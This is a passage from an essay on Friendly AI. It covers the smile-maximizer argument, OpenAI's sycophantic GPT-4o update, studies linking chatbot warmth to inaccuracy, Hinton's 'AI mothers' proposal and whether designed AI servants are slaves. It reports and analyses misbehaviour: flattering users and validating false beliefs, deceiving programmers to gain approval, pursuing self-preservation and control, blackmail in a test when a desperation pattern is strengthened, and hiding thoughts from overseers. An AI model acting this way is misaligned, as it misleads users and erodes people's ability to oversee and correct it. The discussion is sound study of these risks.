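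Yudkowsky also made the 2001 proposal look cruder than it was. The passage he quoted ends one sentence before Hibbard suggests adding health and wealth, and just before the warning about average happiness. These additions would help against the simplest version of the disaster, since a galaxy of smiley faces would contain no healthy people, but a powerful machine might find an unintended way to satisfy each of them too.

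Yudkowsky's best argument assumes that Hibbard's AI can detect human smiles perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it is a superintelligence, it can tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies. The detector has made no mistake, because the smiles are on real human faces, but they are no longer evidence that anyone is happy.

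One commenter on the post thought the machine would please its programmers early on mainly to trick them, since their smiles would be worth almost nothing to it compared with the number it could manufacture later.

Hibbard's newer design relied on people's agreement, and Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy it with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" A careless version of Yudkowsky's own 2001 design could have failed in the same way, and by 2006 he had no finished alternative. He told Hibbard that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, apart from some standard mathematics.

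Yudkowsky therefore had the stronger argument about smiles, because it is dangerous to give a powerful machine a sign of happiness as its goal. By then, however, Hibbard was proposing something closer to a machine that learns from people what they really value, and Yudkowsky did not show that this was impossible.

### The ChatGPT update that people liked

Companies now train AI partly on signs of approval, though much simpler ones than Hibbard had in mind. Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward signal when training an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which it released in April 2025.

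OpenAI's update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is untrue or against their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

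In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, but it did not isolate their effect.

None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The update did well on the automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

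The release finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response to its behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when users' ratings were good.

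The GPT-4o case is milder than anything in the smile dispute. Real people pressed the button, presumably because they liked what they read, so the model didn't fake their approval. But that approval was still a poor guide to whether the answers were good for them. OpenAI could also put the old model back, a remedy that Yudkowsky did not expect to work on a superintelligence.

### What happens when researchers train a chatbot to be warm

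OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show whether a warmer manner by itself makes a chatbot less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, researchers at the University of Oxford, tested this directly. They released their results in July 2025 as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. *Nature* published the final version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

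The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 of the chatbot's replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations: two versions of Meta's Llama, one model each from Mistral and Qwen, and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

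The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

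The average increase was 7.43 points, well below the "10 to 30" in the *Nature* article's abstract. The gap grew when the researchers added personal remarks to the questions, reaching 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but it shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

Warm models were also worse at correcting people. When a user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In the researchers' illustration, a user who is feeling down says the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

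Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- General damage: the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Shorter answers: warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877. Allowing for length reduced the increase in errors only slightly, to 6.99 points.
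- The training itself: the researchers retrained some models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The 2025 version did this with two models, and the *Nature* version added GPT-4o.
- The method: simply instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, could also increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

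The cold models matter most as a comparison because they make it unlikely that just any change of style would have done the damage. But the researchers admit that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. To make replies warm, they used "validating language" along with empathy and informality. A model that learns to validate people's feelings may also validate their mistakes, so some of the increase in errors may come from the validating language. All five models date from 2024, and commercial developers may use more sophisticated training that avoids the problem.

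### Flattery in 2026

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models for sycophancy, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and then measured how flattering advice affected 2,405 people. *Science* published their study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in March 2026.

One test of the models used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of cases, on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included deception and forgery. Across the whole study, they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

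Reddit users can misjudge right and wrong, and affirming someone who asks for ordinary advice can be correct, but the models' readiness to endorse forgery is harder to excuse.

One of the experiments, with 804 participants, varied manner and content separately, much like the table of chatbots. Participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum, then read a reply. The reply either approved or disapproved of their actions and was written in either a warm, humanlike style or a neutral, machinelike one. Approval raised their ratings of how right they had been by about 62% and reduced their willingness to make amends by about 28%. The warmth of the reply had no significant effect on either.

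The Oxford results are compatible with this because the two studies tested different effects. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to sound warm can change what it tells people. Cheng and colleagues kept the verdict the same and found that a warm tone neither added to the harm of bad advice nor protected people from it. A developer who makes a chatbot warmer therefore has to check what it says as well as how it sounds.

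In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic version became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers heard only one side of these conflicts, so some participants may have been right. Participants also rated the sycophantic AI as better and more trustworthy, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "honest" when it had only echoed their views. A company that judges its chatbot by its popularity would have little reason to make it less flattering.

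None of these studies tests Friendliness. The researchers studied chatbots, mostly through single answers or short conversations, while Yudkowsky had superintelligences in mind. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes after being trained to be cold is more accurate, but that doesn't make it Friendly. The evidence supports only the conclusion that people can't judge whether an AI is good for them by how pleasant it is.

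### The case for warmth

Warmth can still be good for people. An enjoyable conversation is a small benefit in itself, and someone who feels respected may be more willing to listen to unwelcome advice. If people would still want kind treatment after knowing more and thinking longer, an AI that followed Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal would have a reason to treat them kindly. Its good manners would then result from its Friendliness, though other AIs could have good manners for other reasons.

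Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide some evidence that making a chatbot more agreeable can make it less accurate. They created four chatbots by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions. An "objective" one put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the objective chatbot was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the one with no special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

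About 400 people then used the chatbots, half of them to discuss political questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, even though its instructions told it to be respectful. They also trusted it less than the ordinary one. Although it was more accurate, people who used it did not end up with detectably better emails, and people changed their opinions about equally often with all four.

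On these tasks, the more agreeable chatbots gave people a better experience with no measurable downside. But the explicitly sycophantic ones scored no better with users than the ordinary chatbot, which was already quite sycophantic and agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. Accuracy also mattered little in these tasks, much less than it would in a question about a heart attack. Naveed and Fain chose debatable topics, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, and the emails were complaints about headphones and noisy neighbors.

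Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy. Cheng and colleagues' experiment shows that a single reply can be warm and still tell people they were wrong, but it gives no sign that the warmth made them more willing to apologize.

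## Whether a Friendly AI needs feelings or friendship

People also misread "Friendly" as meaning fond of us, and the mistake invites an argument like this:

1. People treat one another well because they feel affection.
2. An AI will therefore treat people well only if it feels affection for them.
3. If machines can't feel anything, Friendly AI is impossible. If they can, the way to build one is to give a machine emotions.

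The premise that kindness comes from affection is only partly true. A surgeon can operate carefully on a patient she dislikes, and a doting father can ruin his son's health with sweets. The larger mistake is to conclude that an AI would need affection too. Even if affection lay behind every kind act in history, that would show only how human beings produce kindness. An AI might produce it another way, just as a refrigerator keeps cool without sweating.

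Yudkowsky's 2001 definition did not require any particular internal design, such as a copied instinct for friendship. Later definitions referred to humane values, but an AI can aim at something without having feelings about it, as a chess program aims at checkmate. A better argument that Friendly AI needs feelings would be that affection is the only mechanism likely to work. Several people who want machines to have feelings or friends have argued for something like this engineering claim.

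### Feelings as evolved machinery

The Singularity Institute compared evolved traits appearing in source code to pizzas appearing on palm trees, and the comparison applies to love as much as to revenge. In his 2008 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky recalled old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, but it depends on the mind of the viewer. Someone who expects a machine to grow fond of us makes a similar mistake, because people are lovable mainly to other people.

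*What is Friendly AI?* argued that some human traits are worth copying in an AI, others are not, and some need to be copied in a different form.

A common reply is that emotions are useful, so a clever AI would give them to itself. Yudkowsky answered with the case of a young AI that somebody punches in the nose. It might work out that hitting back deters further punches. Would it then turn this conclusion into an instinct, to save time? People need the instinct because neurons fire only about 200 times a second, which is too slow for careful reasoning in a fight. A processor that runs two billion steps a second can repeat the reasoning on each occasion. Yudkowsky guessed that an instinct would make the AI 0.01% faster, or perhaps 1%. In exchange, the AI would sometimes hit back when this damaged its own goals, so it would do better to keep the reasoning and do without the instinct. (He didn't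 want a Friendly AI to retaliate at all, and chose the example because it was easy to follow.)

The same reasoning applies to tenderness. An AI whose goal is people's welfare can work out that a widow would like company, and keep her company for that reason. An instinct to comfort people would save it very little time, and might send it to a widow who wanted to be alone. But the argument assumes that the AI derives its actions from explicit goals, so it doesn't cover a machine that acquires its habits in some other way.

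Yudkowsky also discussed pain and pleasure, because people often told him that any superintelligence would maximize its own pleasure. He pointed out that pain has several functions in humans, such as discouraging whatever led to an injury and drawing attention to the damage. An AI could do these things by reasoning. In his example, an AI crossing a room gets distracted and slips on a banana peel. It can give less priority to whatever distracted it and more to the part of its program that suggested watching the floor. If it has broken a toe, it can keep its weight off the toe because a worse break would slow it down in other rooms.

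He claimed only that feedback does not require pain or pleasure, not that an AI built this way would feel nothing. Some philosophers think pain is whatever performs these functions, and they might say the AI with the broken toe is in pain.

He considered the absence of selfishness more important, calling it perhaps the most fundamental difference between an evolved human and a Friendly AI. If you pointed at a young AI and said "Look at that!", he suggested, it would turn around to see what was behind it. When judging whose welfare matters, it would include the people nearby and give itself no special place. Natural selection gave humans self-centered goals, and affection is one of the main things that extends their concern to others. A machine that never had selfish goals would not need affection to offset them.

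### Friendship as an exchange

Some people would prefer to earn a machine's friendship, reasoning that if we treat AIs well while they are weak, they will treat us well when they are strong. Yudkowsky examined this idea in "Mutual Friendship", a section of the 2001 book, where he distinguished two reasons for being a good ally.

One reason for an AI to act friendly is immediate advantage. Any intelligent agent has reason to get along with others about as powerful as it is, because they can help or hurt it. This holds even for an AI that wants only to build a 200-foot cheesecake, or one that wants to exterminate humanity. But the reason disappears once the AI no longer needs or fears people.

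Loyalty lasts even when it no longer benefits the loyal person. Yudkowsky thought that humans evolved it partly because people prefer loyal allies and can often tell whether a friend is loyal. An AI would not become loyal just by being intelligent, so programmers would have to build loyalty in. He saw no reason why it would be easier to build an AI that stays Friendly forever if people were once kind to it than one that is Friendly unconditionally.

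The condition also adds risks. People might fail to meet it, or the AI might decide it had repaid its debt by giving its makers 1% of the galaxy and keeping the rest. Yudkowsky conceded that this was "actually a decent payoff" but still less than people could have had. He quoted Michael M. Butler's remark that rough equality between the parties is essential to stable cooperation, a point Butler credited to the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

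This is a strong argument against relying on gratitude from a superintelligence, but it assumes that somebody can build unconditional Friendliness. If nobody can, mutual advantage at least works on AIs with badly chosen goals, as long as they remain near our level.

Yudkowsky expected some readers to complain that a selfless AI would be boring company, and replied, "So what?" He thought people should first build the machines that get humanity safely through the arrival of superintelligence, and could build machines to be friends with later.

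### Why Yudkowsky preferred a machine that isn't a person

LessWrong's wiki entry says a Friendly AI does not need to be sentient, meaning it does not need to have experiences. In 2008 Yudkowsky went further and argued that the first superintelligence should preferably not be sentient.

*[SEQ RERUN] Nonsentient Optimizers* summarizes the post in which Yudkowsky began this argument on 27 December. One danger is that a superintelligence trying to predict what people will do might model them in such detail that the models become conscious and are trapped inside it. To prevent this, programmers would need a way to establish that a process is definitely not a person. He hoped to apply the same knowledge to the AI itself, which would remove many ethical problems.

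In a follow-up he gave the reason he considered strongest, which is that nobody can undo the creation of a person. Programmers who start with a nonsentient AI can make it sentient later, but the reverse would amount to killing somebody. He imagined a lonely sentient AI that creates trillions of companions. They are peaceful, support themselves and can be happy, but they care very strongly about making giant cheesecakes, and they ask for the vote. Humans would have to either oppress people who had done nothing wrong or let a majority devote most of the galaxy to cheesecake. A single sentient superintelligence might cause a similar problem if its interests outweighed those of all humanity.

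These are reasons to want a nonsentient superintelligence, but they don't show that one is possible, and several readers doubted that it is. One thought the concept of "nonsentience" might turn out to be incoherent when examined closely, and compared looking for a test of nonpersonhood to looking for a test of what is not a fairy. If great intelligence always comes with experience, Yudkowsky's preferred option is impossible, and programmers would have to choose between creating a very large new person and creating nothing.

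Whether an AI is sentient and whether it is Friendly are separate questions. A paperclip maximizer might feel intense joy at every paperclip it made and still take people apart to make more.

### Critics who want a nature like ours

Blake, Stahl and Fairweather argue in *Robot Ethics*, an undated abstract, that Friendly AI won't work because it tries to insert human sympathy into an alien mind. They take *Creating Friendly AI* to recommend directives such as "feel sympathetic towards humanity". They expect an AI that can rewrite itself to find that some of its goals conflict, and to discard the artificial ones first. They propose building artificial social beings with a nature similar to ours and treating them as equals, so that an ethics like ours would follow from that nature.

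The institute answered the first part by denying that an AI has a hidden nature for the inserted goals to fight against. *What is Friendly AI?* compares trying to restrain a machine's true self to charging a supposedly locked door and finding it ajar. On this view, the goals that designers give an AI are its nature, and it will protect them for the same reason that the car-factory AI protected green paint. This answer works if the AI has no goals before designers add them, but less well if it picks up other goals along the way. In that case, Blake and colleagues are right to ask which goals would prevail.

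Their own remedy sets a low standard, though. They promise that such an agent would have "no more trouble being good than we do", and admit this is no guarantee. People often fail to be good, especially when they have great power over others.

The politics blog Duck of Minerva raises a different worry. It argues that humans and an AI without *philia*, the Greek word for friendship or fellow feeling, could not understand each other. Such an AI might be "rational" without being "reasonable", and it would not know what a friend is, even if we called it a "friendly AI".

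A machine that misunderstands people can harm them by following their instructions too literally. But understanding people doesn't require being fond of them. A skilled swindler understands his victims very well, and a dog can be devoted to its owner without understanding the owner's finances. The swindler is human, though, and has felt fear and greed himself, so his example doesn't show that a machine with no feelings could understand people as well as he does. If it couldn't, feelings would matter to Friendliness as a source of knowledge about people.

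### Imitating friendship and reasoning about feelings

The philosophers Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson gave "Friendly AI" a different meaning in 2020. They wrote about near-future AI companions and assistants, which they assumed would have no feelings, and not about superintelligence. One of their examples is CIMON, a talking robot on the International Space Station. In a 2018 demonstration, the astronaut Alexander Gerst asked it to play his favorite song. When he asked it to stop, it kept playing, told him he was being mean and asked whether he didn't like being there with it.

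Fröding and Peterson start from Aristotle, who distinguished friendships based on admiration for the other person's character, on pleasure and on usefulness. The best kind requires mutual admiration, and a machine can't return a person's admiration. They therefore propose "as-if friendship", in which an AI imitates enough features of friendship to resemble a friend without being one. A "utility AI" would serve the common good, for example by suggesting the bus to someone about to drive to work in the rain. A "social AI" would act more like a friend to one person. If its user often lied online, it could point out a lie, explain why lying is wrong and help the user practice honesty.

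Fröding and Peterson want this mainly for the sake of the user's character. Aristotle held that people become virtuous through practice, and the two fear that constantly dealing with submissive machines would give people practice in the wrong habits.

This proposal doesn't depend on the emotional misreading, since a machine without feelings can carry it out. But two of its claims are hard to reconcile. Fröding and Peterson first excuse a friendly AI from confronting a user who drinks too much, because only a true friend has to do that. Later they expect a social AI to contradict and reprimand its user when necessary. An AI that is Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense could not always avoid the confrontation, because it would give more weight to the drinker's health than to a pleasant evening.

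The effect on character is also in doubt. A child who learns that a machine has no feelings may practice cruelty on it even if it behaves nicely, and an adult with settled habits may hardly change. If friendly machines took over the care of children and the elderly, people would have fewer chances to practice caring for others.

As-if friendship would be far too weak as a plan for superintelligence, which its inventors never intended it to be. They suggest training AIs on examples of behavior people have identified as virtuous, so that nobody would need to write a complete list of values. But many different rules fit any set of examples, as Yudkowsky had argued about smiles.

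The AI researcher Cindy Mason has tried to program compassion more directly. *Engineering Kindness* (Mason, 2015) describes EM-2, a software agent that takes feelings into account when it makes decisions. Like ordinary programs of this type, EM-2 stores facts and draws conclusions from them, but it also stores statements about its own feelings and other people's. A component called the Irrational Truth Maintenance System keeps its memory consistent as feelings change. For example, if such a program had concluded that a patient wanted a visitor because he was lonely, it would have to reconsider once he no longer felt lonely. Mason based part of the design on Vipassana, a form of meditation that had been used with prisoners in India.

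Mason's 2021 preprint *Artificial Compassion* defines the term as software that has a stake in its user as well as in its task. The agent keeps records of feelings, but Mason does not presume that it "has" them. She hopes to reduce "machine rub off", in which people who are angry at their devices take it out on one another. Much of her evidence concerns human relationships, such as the finding that wounds heal more slowly in couples with a lot of conflict. That evidence gives a reason to want kinder machines, but it can't show that kindness from a machine has the same effect on the body.

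LessWrong's entry on Friendly AI says that a Friendly AI need not be compassionate, yet it lists Mason's 2015 paper as a reference. The entry and the paper are compatible, because EM-2 shows that a program can use information about feelings without anyone claiming that it feels them. A Friendly AI would need a great deal of such information.

### Hinton's call for AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the best-known recent proposal. He told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025 that "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

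Hinton expects any smart AI that acts on its own to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He doubts that people could keep such an AI submissive once it was much cleverer than they were, and says it could manage them as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He therefore argues that developers should give AI "maternal instincts", so that it still cares about people when it no longer has to obey them.

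Hinton added that most of these AI mothers would not want to get rid of the instinct, because they would not want us to die. The institute made much the same argument in 2001, when it expected an AI to protect whatever goals it already had. Hinton also shares its view that good goals are safer than restraints but, unlike the institute, he takes a human emotion as his model.

That motherhood is "the only model we have" is weak evidence that it is the right model. It may be the only example so far because evolution produced it and nobody has built a superintelligence. A baby's control over its mother is also limited. It can make her get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. And babies grow up, while humans might always be less intelligent than the AI.

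Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, objected at the same conference. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, quotes her as calling Hinton's idea "the wrong way to frame it". She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, neither of which is typical of infancy. Emmett Shear, who heads the AI alignment company Softmax, preferred collaborative relationships between people and AI. His approach treats people as adults, but he would have to answer Yudkowsky's point about how long cooperation lasts between very unequal partners.

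Hinton acknowledged that he didn't know how to build the instinct. When asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) took it up with neural networks that learn a disposition called "care", which their own reward is not supposed to be able to change afterward. The paper describes this disposition as learned in origin and instinct-like "only in function", so even a direct attempt to follow Hinton's suggestion doesn't require a machine with a mother's feelings.

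Keeping the disposition may be harder than creating it. At a science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, Hinton again urged developers to build lasting concern for people into AI. But he questioned whether that concern would survive in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which relied on a report by the news agency EFE. He had sounded more confident about this in Las Vegas.

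### Emotions that nobody programmed

The institute's comparison with pizza assumed that nobody was supplying the ingredients of human emotion, but developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of love, spite and grief. A model will be better at predicting the next word of an angry letter if it has learned how anger works. Through the text, it can pick up some of what evolution gave the people who wrote it.

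Yudkowsky noticed a version of this in 2001. In a footnote to the story about the punch, he conceded that a fairly stupid AI might get the idea of hitting back from human literature. It might equally try to strangle its attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of no longer loving it. He treated this as a minor complication, but early chatbots based on language models sometimes behaved similarly.

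In a simple example of such learning, OpenAI researchers in 2017 trained a network only to predict the next character in millions of Amazon reviews. They found that one unit in the network had learned to track whether a review was favorable. When they fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote praise or complaints, respectively.

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported much richer patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models. They had the model write stories about characters who felt particular emotions and recorded its internal activity. They extracted a pattern for each emotion from these recordings, then checked whether the pattern also appeared in other situations where that emotion would make sense. Artificially strengthening some of the patterns changed the model's behavior. For example, strengthening the desperation pattern made the model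 more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario.

This is good evidence against the strong form of the 2001 premise. Something resembling part of human emotional life can appear in a machine without a programmer designing it, and can affect what the machine does. As the researchers themselves said, this isn't evidence that the machine feels anything. A novelist can work out what a jealous husband would do next without being jealous, and a model may use the pattern for jealousy in the same way. The experiments measure what a pattern responds to and what it causes, which can't settle whether the model experiences anything.

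In an interview excerpted by 听雨 (2026), in *Hinton吹哨了*, Hinton said that AIs are already conscious. He cited a paper in which a chatbot asked its researchers whether they were testing it. The researchers wrote that the chatbot was "aware" of the test, and Hinton argued that "aware" means conscious in ordinary speech. But people also use "aware" for having a piece of information and acting on it, which is probably all the researchers meant.

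Designers of a Friendly AI would have to account for the emotional patterns a model learns from human writing, whether or not the model feels anything. They can no longer assume that an AI will have human impulses only if somebody programs them in. They also can't rely on the good impulses, because the same writing describes both devoted mothers and mothers who abandon their children. To find out whether a pattern for affection makes a model safer, researchers would have to strengthen and weaken that pattern and observe how the model treats people, including when it would gain from harming them.

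## Whether a Friendly AI is a servant or a slave

Obeying someone, looking after them and wanting what they want are three different things. People who know that a Friendly AI need not be charming or fond of us may still expect it to be obedient, partly because a "user-friendly" camera is one that does what its user wants with little fuss.

### Orders, interests and ends

Suppose Anna is the only doctor in a village with a fever outbreak. She is exhausted, and when she tells the clinic's AI to order 500 doses of a drug, she names the wrong one.

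- An AI that obeys orders buys 500 doses of the wrong drug.
- An AI that serves Anna's interests looks after Anna. It might urge her to leave before she catches the fever. If a patient died because of her mistake, it might alter the records to protect her career.
- An AI that shares Anna's ends wants the patients to recover, so it points out the mistake. It would go on helping the village if she gave up, and would refuse to sell the drugs to a rich family that wasn't ill, even if she told it to.

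Sharing someone's goals doesn't make you their servant. Two doctors who both want to stop an epidemic can work together for months without either serving the other. Shared goals don't guarantee deference either, since the AI might report Anna's error to the regional hospital against her wishes.

A Friendly AI is most like the assistant that shares Anna's ends. But in 2001 Yudkowsky wanted it to agree with an idealized version of its programmer or, better still, an idealized altruistic human, rather than copy anyone's ends exactly as they are. If Anna disliked one family and meant to treat it last, a Friendly AI would not adopt her grudge. It would care about Anna's interests too, but as those of one villager among many.

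### The comparison with Martin Luther King

In the FAQ of his 2001 book, Yudkowsky wrote, "A Friendly AI isn't a tool". A toaster oven is a tool because it doesn't know it is supposed to make toast, and it will set fire to bread as blindly as it toasts it. A Friendly AI would be able to examine its own source code and replay its own thoughts. Once it had grown up, it would refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from anyone else. If one of them phoned Anna's clinic and asked for the first doses to go to his relatives, the AI would treat the request as it would a stranger's.

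He chose Martin Luther King as his example of an independent mind with a sophisticated moral philosophy. When people asked whether AIs would serve their own goals instead of humanity's, he replied that Friendliness would be the AI's own goal, not a "slave mentality" laid over other desires. He said that he was an altruist because he wanted to be, and that he hoped to give an AI whatever made him want it.

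Only a mature AI would have this independence. Yudkowsky expected a young one to follow its programmers' judgment even when they seemed wrong, because they would have more common sense and would more often be right. The AI might therefore look merely obedient for years, until it had learned enough to disagree for good reasons.

### Djinns, golems and Asimov's laws

Yudkowsky thought that old stories had taught people to worry about the wrong things. A djinn resents taking orders, so it follows the exact words of a wish to thwart what the wisher meant. For example, it turns someone who asks for renewed youth into a baby. A golem, a figure brought to life by its maker, may bear no grudge but misunderstand its orders and polish the dishes until they are as thin as paper. These stories suggest that a powerful servant needs very carefully worded orders and strong restraints.

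He called this outlook the "adversarial attitude". People who have it expect an AI to turn against them as a mistreated human might, so they fear every improvement in its abilities and try to "enslave or cripple" it. He pointed out that when you decide to cross the street, you don't worry that you will take "crossing" to mean paving it over. People don't need a contract to interpret their own wishes correctly. He therefore wanted programmers to give the AI whatever in their own minds had produced a wish, instead of ordering it to carry out the wish.

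The most famous restraints are the laws that Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his fiction and first listed in full in 1942. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two rules. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot's brain would become unstable without the rule against harm.

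Yudkowsky called this a pipe dream, because a mind that can think freely can find a way around a rule. He imagined programmers adding code that made an AI believe the sky was green and ignore any evidence against it. A young AI would believe it, but one that could examine its own beliefs would eventually notice the error and correct it. It would treat a rule against harming people the same way if it saw no reason for the rule. The programmers would then need a second rule to protect the first, and more rules to stop the AI from thinking about certain subjects. He called this the "Adversarial Swamp".

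If someone replaced an AI's fast sorting method with a slow one, the AI would put the fast one back because it would have its own reasons to want it. Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to do the same if someone deleted its concern for people.

This is a good argument against relying on rules inside a machine that can rewrite itself. It is a weaker argument against restraints the machine can't reach, such as a lock on the clinic's medicine cabinet. Yudkowsky would not have relied on these either, since he thought it unsafe to assume that people could forcibly contain a superintelligence.

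His own glossary, however, made the mistake easier. It explains Friendliness partly by describing an AI that "does what you ask", as long as this doesn't hurt anyone else. Those are Asimov's rules about harm and obedience, in the same order of priority. Fulfilling requests was only part of his provisional answer, but a newcomer who looked up the word could reasonably picture a servant who refuses a request only when it would hurt someone.

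### Why Gandhi did not choose to be evil

Even without a rule against changing its goals, a Friendly AI would have a reason not to adopt harmful ones. It could put them into its own goal system, but it would see that as a harmful act. Yudkowsky compared the AI to Gandhi, who had the capacity to become evil but no reason to, because he cared about people and becoming evil would have hurt them.

The argument explains why an AI's goals might last, but it doesn't show that they are good. A paperclip maximizer would protect its goal of making paperclips just as firmly. The argument also covers only deliberate changes, and people are more likely to become cruel in small steps, with an excuse for each, than by deciding to. Yudkowsky acknowledged that whether an AI's developing philosophy would stay Friendly was "a different question".

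He proposed holding "wisdom tournaments". Programmers would test a version of the AI with half its brain shut down, with false information, and with bugs they had deliberately added to its code. They could be more confident in its Friendliness if it still made good decisions under moral pressure that would have broken Gandhi.

Yudkowsky also expected a Friendly AI to accept safeguards willingly. If asked about another new, untested AI, it would recommend precautions, and since it had no tendency to favor itself, it would recommend the same ones for itself while it was young. One precaution was to record its thoughts in human-readable form in storage it could not alter. If a later version decided to hide its thoughts from the programmers, it would more likely have gone wrong than have found a good reason, so the present AI would want to make hiding them impossible.

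A human prisoner might resent such a record, but a Friendly AI would want one to serve its own goals. However, an AI that was never Friendly might agree just as readily to avoid suspicion, so an AI's consent would be useful only if the record really was beyond its reach.

### The slavery objection

One LessWrong commenter disliked the name "Friendly AI" because the methods behind it involve no friendship or mutual benefit, and thought that "slave AI" would be more accurate. The objection can be set out like this:

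1. A Friendly AI could be a person, meaning a being that matters morally as much as a human does.
2. Its designers would choose its basic desires so that it worked for the good of humans.
3. It is slavery, or wrong for similar reasons, to create a person who works for others and can't want anything else.
4. Designers who built such an AI would therefore wrong it.

Some people think an AI should not count as a person at all. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Joanna Bryson argues that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as slaves, "not companion peers". Yudkowsky took the possibility of a conscious AI more seriously, which is partly why he later preferred a superintelligence that was not sentient. If designers can build such a system, using it would not enslave anyone.

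Even if the AI is a person, defenders of Friendly AI can deny that it is a slave, because a slaveholder overrides somebody's existing will and a new AI has no earlier will to override. Its designers can't create a mind without values and then ask it which values it wants. Giving a new mind its values is therefore different from kidnapping an adult and altering her brain until she enjoys captivity.

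This answers the charge of coercion, but slavery may involve more than coercion. A slaveholder who could breed people to love working in his fields would not have to force them to work or stop them from escaping. Most of us would still think he was doing something terrible, because he had shaped their desires for his own benefit.

Philosophers who share this complaint disagree about what exactly is wrong. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing an AI with moral status to be a willing servant violates its autonomy. Chomansky's *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) objects to obedient artificial servants of human-level intelligence because creating them would show the vice of manipulativeness. Chomansky's objection has the advantage of concerning the makers' conduct, so it doesn't require showing that the servant would have been better off with different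 desires.

Pruss (2026) goes further and argues that nobody has the right to impose a purpose on a person's life. In his view, people make artifacts to serve their own purposes, so they would treat an artificial person as a mere means. He thinks this would be wrong even if their only purpose was for the AI to live freely. If he is right, making an artificial person more independent can't solve the problem, and people should not create one at all. But parents sometimes have a child because they hope to see someone grow up free, and this hardly seems to wrong the child. Pruss's other point, that an AI's makers would choose its most basic purposes, is stronger because parents do not have that much control.

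### Petersen's defense of designed servants

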